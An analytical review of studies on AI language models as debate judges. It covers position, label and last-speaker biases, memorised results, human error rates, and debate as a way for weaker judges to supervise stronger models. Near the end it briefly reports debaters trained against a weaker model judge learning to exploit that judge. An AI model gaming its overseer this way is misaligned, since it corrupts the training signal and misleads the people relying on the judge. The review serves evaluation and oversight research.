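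## Can an AI judge match the votes for the wrong reasons?

The debater who wrote last won 67.5% of 6,058 debates on debate.org, so a program that always picked that debater would have matched the voters that often without reading the arguments. An AI judge that favours the debater who wrote last matches many of the same votes, and its agreement rate doesn't show how many of those matches came from following the arguments.

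The 67.5% figure comes from a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Liu and colleagues. The study also contains the most detailed published tests of what sways an AI debate judge besides the arguments. Both models are long out of date, but researchers could run the same tests on any model.

### How GPT-4 reached 86%

Liu and colleagues used debates of three to five rounds and dropped any in which a debater had forfeited. They counted only the votes for "more convincing arguments", ignoring conduct, sources and spelling, and kept a debate only if one side led by more than two votes. The remaining three-round debates averaged 10 votes and a margin of 5.5, so if nobody voted for a tie, the average split was nearly 8 to 2.

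They then sampled 500 debates of each length. GPT-4 matched the voters in 86.2% of the 1,500 debates and GPT-3.5 in 82.0%, compared with 80.0% for the best earlier classifier on a similar set. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, matched them in 65.7%, no better than the last-speaker rule.

GPT-4's best result from four sets of labels for the debaters was 86.2%, when the prompt called them "1" and "−1". It scored 79.7% when the prompt called them "Pro" and "Con". The 95% interval around 86.2% is only about two points either way, so the labels affected the score more than sampling error did.

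Keeping only clear wins also made the task easier. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from the same site, required only three votes per debate, and allowed ties. GPT-4 matched 60.5% of these verdicts, about the same as the average voter (60.7%), while random answers would match 33%.

The filter doesn't explain the whole drop from 86.2% to 60.5%. Rescala and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4, gave it a third possible answer, and cut the final rounds from debates that were too long for the model with the shortest input limit. They also excluded debates in which one person had written over 25% more than the other, so their models couldn't do well just by choosing the side that wrote more.

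### Did the models beat people?

Two of the 2024 study's authors each judged 75 debates. One matched the voters in 58 of them (77.3%) and the other in 59 (78.7%). The 95% intervals are about 67% to 85% and 68% to 86%, so GPT-4's 86.2% is just above the first range and just inside the top of the second. But GPT-4's score comes from a different and much larger set of debates.

On the same 75 debates, GPT-4 matched the vote in 63 (84.0%), five more than one author and four more than the other. Neither lead can be statistically significant. Even if GPT-4 matched the vote in every debate where the author did, a McNemar test gives p = 0.06 for a lead of five and p = 0.13 for a lead of four. GPT-3.5 scored 79.7%, which looks like 59 out of 74 with one answer missing, so it did about as well as the two authors.

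According to the paper's abstract, the models exceed humans, but in the results section they are only "on par" with humans. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, and only in comparison with two people who were also running the study. Even if the models had matched the votes more often than these two people, that would not show who judged better, because a model that shares the voters' habits can match their choices more often than a careful reader who doesn't.

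### Labels, options and the last word

To look for such habits, Liu and colleagues built a balanced sample of 1,300 debates. The side in favour (Pro) won half of them and wrote last in half of them, and writing last was unrelated to winning. This meant that neither the side nor the order of writing helped to predict the winner. If a model still favoured one side or whoever wrote last, it could not be because they won more often in the sample.

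The prompt ended by naming the two possible answers, and both models favoured the second one. When the prompt always named Con second, GPT-3.5 chose Con 3 to 15 percentage points more often than when the order was random, depending on the labels. GPT-4 chose Con 2 to 4 points more often.

The labels mattered more. Liu and colleagues called Pro "A" and Con "B", then swapped the letters and asked again. A judge that follows the arguments should change its letter and keep its winner. The table shows how often the models kept the label and changed the winner:

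| Labels | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18% | 3% |
| P and C | 20% | 11% |
| 1 and −1 | 45% | 14% |
| Pro and Con | 34% | 45% |

Most of these changes went in one direction. With the labels "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 chose "−1" both before and after the swap in 556 debates, and "1" both times in 33. Swapping "Pro" and "Con" is a less fair test, because the debater labelled "Con" was then arguing for the motion, which might confuse a person too. The order of the options, which varied at random, may also have caused some changes.

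A judge should reach the same verdict whether it is asked for the winner or the loser. With the labels "A" and "B", asking for the loser lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 84.5% to 80.9%, but it lowered GPT-3.5's from 82.0% to 37.7%. If GPT-3.5 had answered "B" every time, naming Con as the loser, it would have scored about 40%. Since it favoured both the letter "B" and the second option, it may have answered "B" almost every time.

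Both models were also more likely to choose the side that wrote last. With the labels "A" and "B", GPT-3.5 chose Pro in 61% of the balanced debates when Pro wrote last and in 33% when Con did. For GPT-4, the figures were 55% and 45%. With other labels, the gap was 26 to 34 points for GPT-3.5 and 6 to 8 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also favoured the last team in the PanelBench tournament debates.

The wording of the prompt had far more influence on long debates. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 52 Intelligence Squared debates, which average more than 17,000 words. The audiences had chosen each side in 26 of them. When Con was "B" and came second in the list of options, GPT-4 chose Con in 49 debates. When Con was "A" and came first, it chose Con in two. GPT-4 could therefore have agreed with the audiences in at most 29 debates under the first prompt and 28 under the second.

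Speaking order made a smaller difference in these debates. GPT-4 chose Pro in 11 of the 26 debates where Pro spoke last and in 7 of the 26 where Con spoke last. Liu and colleagues describe this as consistent with their other findings, but a gap of four debates could easily be due to chance.

### How a shared preference raises the score

GPT-3.5's preference for the last speaker helped it on debate.org because the voters' choices leaned the same way. With the labels "A" and "B", it named the last speaker in 64% of the balanced debates. That means it was right 27 points more often when the last speaker had won than when the first speaker had. In the balanced sample, each kind of debate makes up half of the total. On the site as a whole, the last speaker won 67.5% of the time, so the debates that suited GPT-3.5 counted for more. Its agreement rate rises by

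(0.675 − 0.5) × 27 ≈ 5 points

without any improvement in its judging. The same calculation gives about 2 points for GPT-4.

A preference for Con can help in the same way, because Con won about 60% of the ordinary sample. GPT-4 chose Con in 60% of the balanced debates when the labels were "1" and "−1", compared with 50% when they were "A" and "B". On the ordinary sample, a lean of that size would add about 2 points, roughly the improvement GPT-4 showed with "1" and "−1" (86.2% against 84.5%). GPT-4's best result may therefore be partly due to labels that happened to push it towards the side that won more often. A stronger push doesn't necessarily help, because it also overrides correct answers. GPT-4 did worst with "Pro" and "Con", the labels that swayed it most.

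These corrections are small compared with the 19-point gap between GPT-4 and the last-speaker rule. GPT-4 must have been using something in the text besides who spoke last, though that may have included other shortcuts as well as the arguments.

An AI judge may match human votes because both favour longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken chatbot answers, reports that people favoured longer answers by 12.9% and AI judges by 17.3%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses 800 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Only one reply in each pair had succeeded. A simple model that used only the number of words picked the successful reply 59.3% of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini, which read both replies,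 was right 56.9% of the time. The difference could be chance, but reading the replies gave no visible advantage over counting words.

Whether favouring the last speaker is a fault depends on what the judge is for. The last speaker can reply to everything without being answered, so voters may find that side more convincing, and a program that forecasts votes should take this into account. An adjudicator should credit the last speaker for good replies but not for new arguments that came too late, and a fixed preference for the last speaker doesn't separate the two.

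People sometimes favour the first speaker instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges had to decide which side was correct. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker in about 61% of debates. GPT-3.5's preference for the last speaker raised its agreement with debate.org's voters but would have lowered its agreement with these judges.

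### A jury that favoured the Opposition

Lopsided results are hard to interpret without human verdicts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* reports 60 debates among ten language models on six motions. The jury was two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. Each judge named a winner and gave a confidence score, and the side with the higher total confidence won.

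The jury was unanimous in 23 of the 60 debates (38%). It split 5–1 in 11, 4–2 in 19 and 3–3 in seven. The research team considered this poor agreement, but the average pair of judges agreed 70% of the time, slightly more than the 64% for human judges in the National Debate Tournament's knockout rounds. The comparison makes the jury look better than it should, because two copies of one model are likely to agree. Miyaguchi and Johnston likewise found that model family partly explained the agreement among their AI judges. The team also found that a judge could give a different verdict when it read the same debate again.

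The Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%). If both sides had equal chances, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. The team had added details to the motions to make them fair to both sides, and could not explain the result.

The motions may still have favoured the Opposition. Four of the six proposed detailed new rules, such as a 15% cap on any individual's voting rights in a large social media company, and such rules may be easier to attack than defend. Or the judges may have favoured whichever side came last in the transcript. Their instructions list the Proposition's speech before the Opposition's in every round.

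Swapping the two speeches in each round could have helped to separate these explanations. The debaters wrote each round's speeches at the same time, without seeing their opponent's, so the Opposition gained no real advantage from coming second, and the debate would have remained coherent after the swap. If the Opposition had then won much less often, the original order would have been at least partly responsible for its wins.

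The team instead left the jury's verdicts out of its main findings, partly because it had no verdicts from human experts to check them against. Expert verdicts would have shown whether the Opposition deserved to win 43 debates, which swapping can't show.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, varied the order of the speeches. Four language models debated 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In some debates, the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying. The second debater won significantly more than half of these debates in every pairing of models except one. The judge might have been biased towards the second speech, or the second debater might have argued better because it could read the first speech. In other debates, both sides wrote at the same time, and the judge read each debate in both orders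 to cancel out any preference for the first or second speech.

De Wynter and Yuan's models also favoured the second player, but in their debates that player was usually a language model. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model debate in both positions.

### Does the judge already know the answer?

Haiku also tended to choose the same answer to a question no matter who argued for it. On a given question, it chose the same answer in about 85% of debates, compared with about 60% expected from coin flips. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the judge's own beliefs, but acknowledge that some positions may be easier to defend. If an audience shares the judge's opinion of a motion, the two can agree on the winner even if the judge gives little weight to the speeches.

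A model may also have seen a debate's result during training. Debate.org showed the votes alongside the arguments, and Intelligence Squared and the major tournaments publish their results. Rescala and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 excerpts from debate.org and could not get it to produce the complete texts, but they say this doesn't rule out that it had seen them. A model might also have learned who won a debate without being able to reproduce the text. Some of the researchers' prompts told the model to treat the date of the debate as today and to assume no knowledge of later events, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned.

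Arnaudo and colleagues ran a more informative check on ChangeMyView. They asked GPT-5.4 mini whether each reply in 1,600 exchanges had changed the poster's mind. In one version they removed anything that identified the forum, and in the other they named it and explained how users mark successful replies, which should make a remembered result easier to retrieve. Accuracy was 53.6% in both versions, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.4 to +2.3 percentage points.

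This check could miss a model that recognised an exchange from its text alone, because naming the forum would not improve its answers. But such a model should score much higher than GPT-5.4 mini's 53.6%, which is close to the 50% expected from random answers. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have memorised few of these results, if any. It tended to answer "no", and judged 69% of the unsuccessful replies correctly but only 38% of the successful ones.

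General knowledge of public opinion is harder to detect than a remembered result. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a test of whether three models could recall published survey figures. When the models could answer "unknown", they did so all 180 times. When the researchers removed that option, two of the models gave estimates with average errors of 7.1 and 7.3 percentage points. Their errors had been 7.7 and 8.8 points earlier, when they weren't given the survey's name. The models may have had a rough idea of the results, even though they had first answered "unknown". They weren't copying a table, since their answers were too far off and repeated many of their earlier mistakes.

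An AI judge could predict some debate results from a rough idea of public opinion alone. This would work best when the audience votes only at the end, as at the Cambridge Union, and less well under the swing rule.

Researchers could measure how much an AI judge relies on the debate itself by also testing it with only the motion and the voting rule. Suppose it picks the winner in 65% of debates from the motion alone and in 70% when it also reads the transcript. The transcript then adds only five percentage points, so reporting "70% agreement" would overstate how well the judge follows a debate. The 65% wouldn't necessarily come from memory or prejudice, because one side of a motion can be easier to argue. Running the same test on debates held after the model's training ended would rule out remembered results.

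There seem to be no published tests of either kind for AI debate judges. Testing on new debates is hard partly because there are so few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% agreement on old debates to 65% on new ones, a researcher would need about 330 of each. Intelligence Squared took nine years to produce the 108 debates in Zhang and colleagues' set. A motion-only test needs no new debates and costs very little.

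### Do newer models have the same biases?

Liu and colleagues warned that the biases they found might disappear in later models. No one seems to have published a repeat of their debate.org tests on models from 2026, so the best evidence comes from other tasks and slightly older judges.

Position bias varies a good deal between models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than it affected the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, showing every pair in both orders and making the judge choose one summary each time. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

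A high rate of reversals can come from inconsistency as well as from a preference for one position. A judge that flipped a coin would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs. To tell bias from inconsistency, researchers also need to report how often the judge chose each position.

Some recent results show almost no bias. When Arnaudo and colleagues had a language model compare job applicants' cover letters, they estimated it would favour the first of two equally good letters 50.1% of the time, with an interval of about 49% to 51%. But the letters were short, and the model compared them on one quality at a time. GPT-4's results on Intelligence Squared suggest that a judge can be fairly steady on short texts and very unsteady on long ones, so a good result on cover letters is weak evidence of how a judge would do on an hour-long debate.

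### Checks that separate judging from shortcuts

Most of the checks need only more runs of the model on debates that researchers already have:

| Check | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Swap the labels and the order of the options | The winner changes although the debate is the same |
| Ask for the loser | The judge names the same side as when asked for the winner |
| Swap speeches that the debaters wrote simultaneously | The verdict follows the position in the transcript |
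| Balance the sample by winning side and last speaker | Agreement falls well below the rate on the ordinary sample |
| Score simple rules, such as "the last speaker" or "the longer text" | The judge does little better than the best rule |
| Give the judge only the motion | Agreement is nearly as high as with the transcript |
| Use debates held after training ended | Agreement is lower than on similar older debates |

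Researchers can remove some of these biases by averaging. If they run every debate with both sets of labels and both orders of the options, a preference for "B" or for the second option helps each side equally. If the winner changes with the prompt, they can record the debate as undecided. Averaging can't remove a preference for the first or last speaker in an ordinary debate, because each speech replies to the one before it, so the order can't be reversed. Researchers have to balance the sample instead, or report the agreement rate separately for debates that the first speaker won and debates that the last speaker won.

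Better prompts may also help. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments in online debates with those from a formal method that scores arguments by how they support and attack one another. With plain instructions, the models did worse on longer arguments, and their performance depended on where an argument came in the debate. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt reduced both effects. The paper did not compare the rankings with human votes.

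A new prompt can also add a second bias instead of removing the first. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner and to avoid being influenced by the order of the responses. It then favoured Pro more than it had when the options came in random order. Since the prompt always named Con second, the researchers suspected that the explanation had added a bias towards Pro that worked against the original bias. The two could partly cancel out on one set of debates but not on another, so any new prompt needs the same checks as the old one.

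An AI judge could pass every check in the table and still be responding to confident wording or a tidy structure. Researchers could test this more directly by removing the argument that human adjudicators considered decisive, then running the judge again to see whether its verdict or confidence changes. As a comparison, they could remove a passage of the same length that no adjudicator mentioned. The National Debate Tournament's written ballots identify the arguments that decided several finals, but researchers would still need transcripts of the speeches.

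## Does agreeing with the vote mean judging correctly?

When a debate question has a known answer, researchers can check both the human judges and the AI judge against it. They can't do this for a vote on abolishing the death penalty. In four experiments with known answers, people chose the wrong side between 12% and 42% of the time. An AI judge that agreed with those people every time would have been wrong just as often.

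### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The usual design gives the debaters information that the judge lacks. Two debaters read a short story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only what they write and quote, and has to choose the right answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 people, mostly university debaters, as both debaters and judges. The stories were old science fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotes as genuine. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round, for a small deduction in points. For comparison, the team ran consultancies, in which a single adviser defended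 the right answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions from the same collection but had language models debate them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debater used the version that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions, and language models also acted as judges.

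| Debaters or adviser | Judges | Right after a debate | Right after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% |

The first row covers 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04). The second covers 87 debates and 76 consultancies. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges in consultancies were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This may be why adding a second debater didn't help.

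Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, so the debates helped them. The 953 judgments cover few questions, with about 20 judgments per question, but people were right in 86% to 92% of debates in earlier rounds that used other questions. The model judges are now several generations old, so their 12-point deficit is weak evidence about current ones.

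Even this answer key depends partly on human judgment. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answer was correct, the debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3% of the time. The team therefore estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

### When a debate helps a weak judge

In both experiments, a debater could help the judge by quoting the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed that advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The paper used 976 programming tasks, 120 puzzles, and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

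Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was present. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, and the better critic and the judge's checking always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

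The size of the benefit depends on how researchers score the judge. Suppose the proposer solves 74 of 100 tasks, about the rate of the strongest programming model in the experiment. A judge that approves every solution is right 74% of the time but catches no mistakes. A judge that approves 60 of the 74 correct solutions and rejects 14 of the 26 wrong ones is also right 74% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Average accuracy on right and wrong solutions |
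|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 74% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Catches 14 of the 26 mistakes | 74% | 0.67 | 67% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.47 | 50% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the correct solutions and one for the wrong ones. The researchers chose it because an adviser who argues for every solution makes judges approve more of them, which raises accuracy whenever most solutions are correct. If the judge in the first row had come from consultancy and the one in the second from debate, debate would have shown no benefit in accuracy but a large one in macro-F1.

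But macro-F1 is also biased, because it scores the coin above the judge that approves everything, even though neither distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. A debate format could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges approve less often. The measure in the last column scores the coin and that judge equally, so it is safer. In the actual experiment, debate reduced wrongful approvals in the three successful pairings and left wrongful rejections about the same, so the judges improved on all of these measures, though by different amounts.

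### How often people are wrong, and how sure they are

The judges in the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues worked in favourable conditions. They had practised, they could trust the quotations, and few already had an opinion about the story. People do worse when they already hold views on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and were wrong in 30% of them.

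In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy barely changed it. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in the debate condition, which puts the interval around 58% at 47% to 67%. The debates helped, but the result doesn't show that people did better than chance after reading them.

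Some of these wrong verdicts were reasonable responses to a bad debate. Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes in debates between people. In 46% of these cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument (some debates had both faults). Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of the mistakes in their debates to the correct debater's poor choice of quotations.

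Researchers can discount votes that people cast with low confidence, but how much this helps varies from one experiment to another. Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, underconfident. Dropping every verdict with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy to 94%. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, and were right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. Among participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* who read debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100.

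In the COVID-19 experiment, people had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If people had made the same choices but said "70% sure" every time, they would have scored 0.21. Taken at face value, their confidence ratings were therefore less accurate than a constant 70%. The ratings might still have been useful for ranking verdicts by reliability, because general overconfidence also raises the score.

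Khan and colleagues raised accuracy on debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, weighted voting was 65.3% accurate and ordinary majority voting 62.5%, a difference of about two groups out of 72. Talking after the debate didn't make participants more accurate, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Ordinary audience ballots don't record confidence, so researchers can't apply confidence weighting to the Intelligence Squared results.

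### Do AI judges and people make the same mistakes?

In the COVID-19 debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, so the two look interchangeable. Yet they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims. If these rates cover the same sessions, they determine how often each was right:

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54% | 16% |
| Person wrong | 16% | 14% |

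The person and GPT-4o were both wrong 14% of the time, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Some claims evidently misled both people and GPT-4o. But when the person was wrong, GPT-4o was still right 53% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.24, so together they were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent judges. On another task, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

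The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of individual participants by giving it personas that matched their age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. In debates, the personas raised its accuracy from 77% to 78%, while its agreement with people stayed about the same, at 66.1%. A developer choosing between the two versions by agreement would have slightly favored the less accurate one.

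Khan and colleagues found another sign that models and people respond to different things. They rated debaters by how often each persuaded model judges, then showed people debates by two of the lower-rated ones, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The two had very similar results with human judges, even though their ratings were far apart. GPT-4-Turbo was also consistently overconfident as a judge, a problem people mostly avoided. In some cases it was over 98% sure of a verdict, then reversed it when the two answers swapped places.

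### Motions without an answer key

Most motions that audiences vote on have no answer key. Michael and colleagues point out that even questions about a story can be ambiguous, though their judges could resolve this by asking what the question's writer meant. They add that when a real user asks an AI system an ambiguous question, the answer depends on that user's situation, values and goals. In an audience of 400, each person has their own values, so it's hard to say what the audience's vote could be right or wrong about.

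Perhaps the vote can't be wrong, because the winner of a debate is whoever the vote names. In an election, the candidate with the most valid votes wins, however badly informed the voters were, and a forecaster who predicted otherwise made a mistake. If debates work the same way, an AI judge is accurate whenever it agrees with the vote, and the vote contains no errors to correct. This view would also stop people from excusing a bad AI judge by claiming that the audience got it wrong.

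People who judge debates don't seem to think that their votes create the winner. Panels at the world championships discuss a debate before they vote on it. A judge who discovers she missed a rebuttal changes her ranking because she thinks the old one was mistaken. If the vote created the winner, there would be nothing for the discussion to correct. One could reply that only the final, considered vote counts, but that suits a tournament panel much better than an audience that votes on its way out of the hall.

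Alternatively, one side may have argued better, and the vote may be weak evidence of which side did. The readers hired for *Winning on the Merits* found more strong topics on the winning side without knowing the results. People who judged debates about stories they hadn't read did far better than chance using only the arguments and quotations. Someone who can do that can presumably recognise some of the good arguments in a debate about taxes. Weak evidence accumulates, so over several hundred debates, a judge that follows the arguments should agree with the votes more often than one that guesses.

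Nobody knows how weak the evidence is. If audiences often favour the worse-argued side, a program that forecasts their politics could easily agree with them more than a perfect judge would. Experiments with known answers can't show how weak the evidence is, because Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. Their judges also had no stake in the stories, whereas voters on debate.org mostly sided with debaters who shared their politics.

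A researcher could also assess the judge's reasons instead of its verdicts. Many claims about a debate are easy to check even when the verdict isn't. If an AI judge writes that the opposition never answered the argument about cost, anyone can check that against the transcript. One debate can yield a dozen such claims but only one winner, which helps when transcripts are scarce. There is some evidence that the kind of reason a person gives is related to accuracy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people who justified their choice by physical evidence were right more often than those who gave other reasons.

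But sound reasons alone don't determine a winner. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed closely about the individual arguments and much less about who had won. Two careful judges can both accept that a curfew would reduce crime and confine innocent people, and still disagree about which matters more. Some models' argument scores also matched their chosen winners poorly, which suggests that the written reasons may have had no influence on the verdict.

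Someone who only wants to forecast the next vote at the Cambridge Union can treat the audience's vote as the correct answer. For testing an AI adjudicator, it seems better to treat votes as weak evidence and also check the adjudicator's reasons, since one that keeps misreporting what the speakers said is unreliable even if it often picks the same winner as the audience.

### Replacing the human judge in safety research

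Safety researchers use models in place of human judges for two purposes. Some want to know how people would respond to a debate, but human participants are slow and expensive. These researchers need a model that predicts people's judgments, including their mistakes. If a misleading argument fools most people, a model that rejects it will make the debate look safer than it is. Other researchers want the model itself to supervise a stronger system, so they need it to judge correctly, especially where people would be wrong.

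Agreement with human verdicts measures only how well a model predicts those verdicts. When people judge a debate wrongly, a model scores higher by repeating their mistake than by judging correctly.

When a debate has no known correct answer, researchers can directly test only how well a model predicts people's judgments. Some of the models tested by Sternlicht and colleagues agreed with people about speeches as well as people agreed with one another. Those models could be useful for predicting how people would rate a new speech, but this agreement can't show that the models' ratings are correct when they differ from people's.

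Even for prediction, a single agreement rate can mislead. GPT-4o agreed with people on 67.9% of claims after debates but on only 52.2% after consultancies, which is close to a coin flip. Someone who had checked agreement only on debates might have used GPT-4o to compare the two formats, and could have got a badly wrong result. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while their model judge was 22 points more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, reading a debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 6, from 85% to 79% (p = 0.07). A team that relied on the models would have overestimated how much debate helped people in the first experiment and might have missed the benefit in the second.

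Training a model to judge like a person is also different from training it to judge correctly. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates. Its accuracy improved when they trained it to give the correct answer, but fell when they trained it to reproduce the human judges' reasoning. They suspect that imitation kept the model from learning to weigh the arguments well. The result comes from one old model and a small set of examples, so a stronger model might not have the same difficulty.

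*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that when a judge's verdicts are used as a training signal, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because approval reinforces flawed reasoning while rejection only withholds a reward. An agreement rate counts both mistakes equally. A rate measured before training may also no longer hold afterward, if the debaters have found arguments that persuade the model but not people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

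A test for a supervising model therefore needs debates with known answers, and researchers should report the model's accuracy separately on the ones that people got wrong. If people are wrong 12% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need more than 800 debates to collect 100 human mistakes. At the 30% error rate of the COVID-19 debates, they would need about 330. They could use fewer by choosing questions that people often get wrong, as long as different people then judged the debates.
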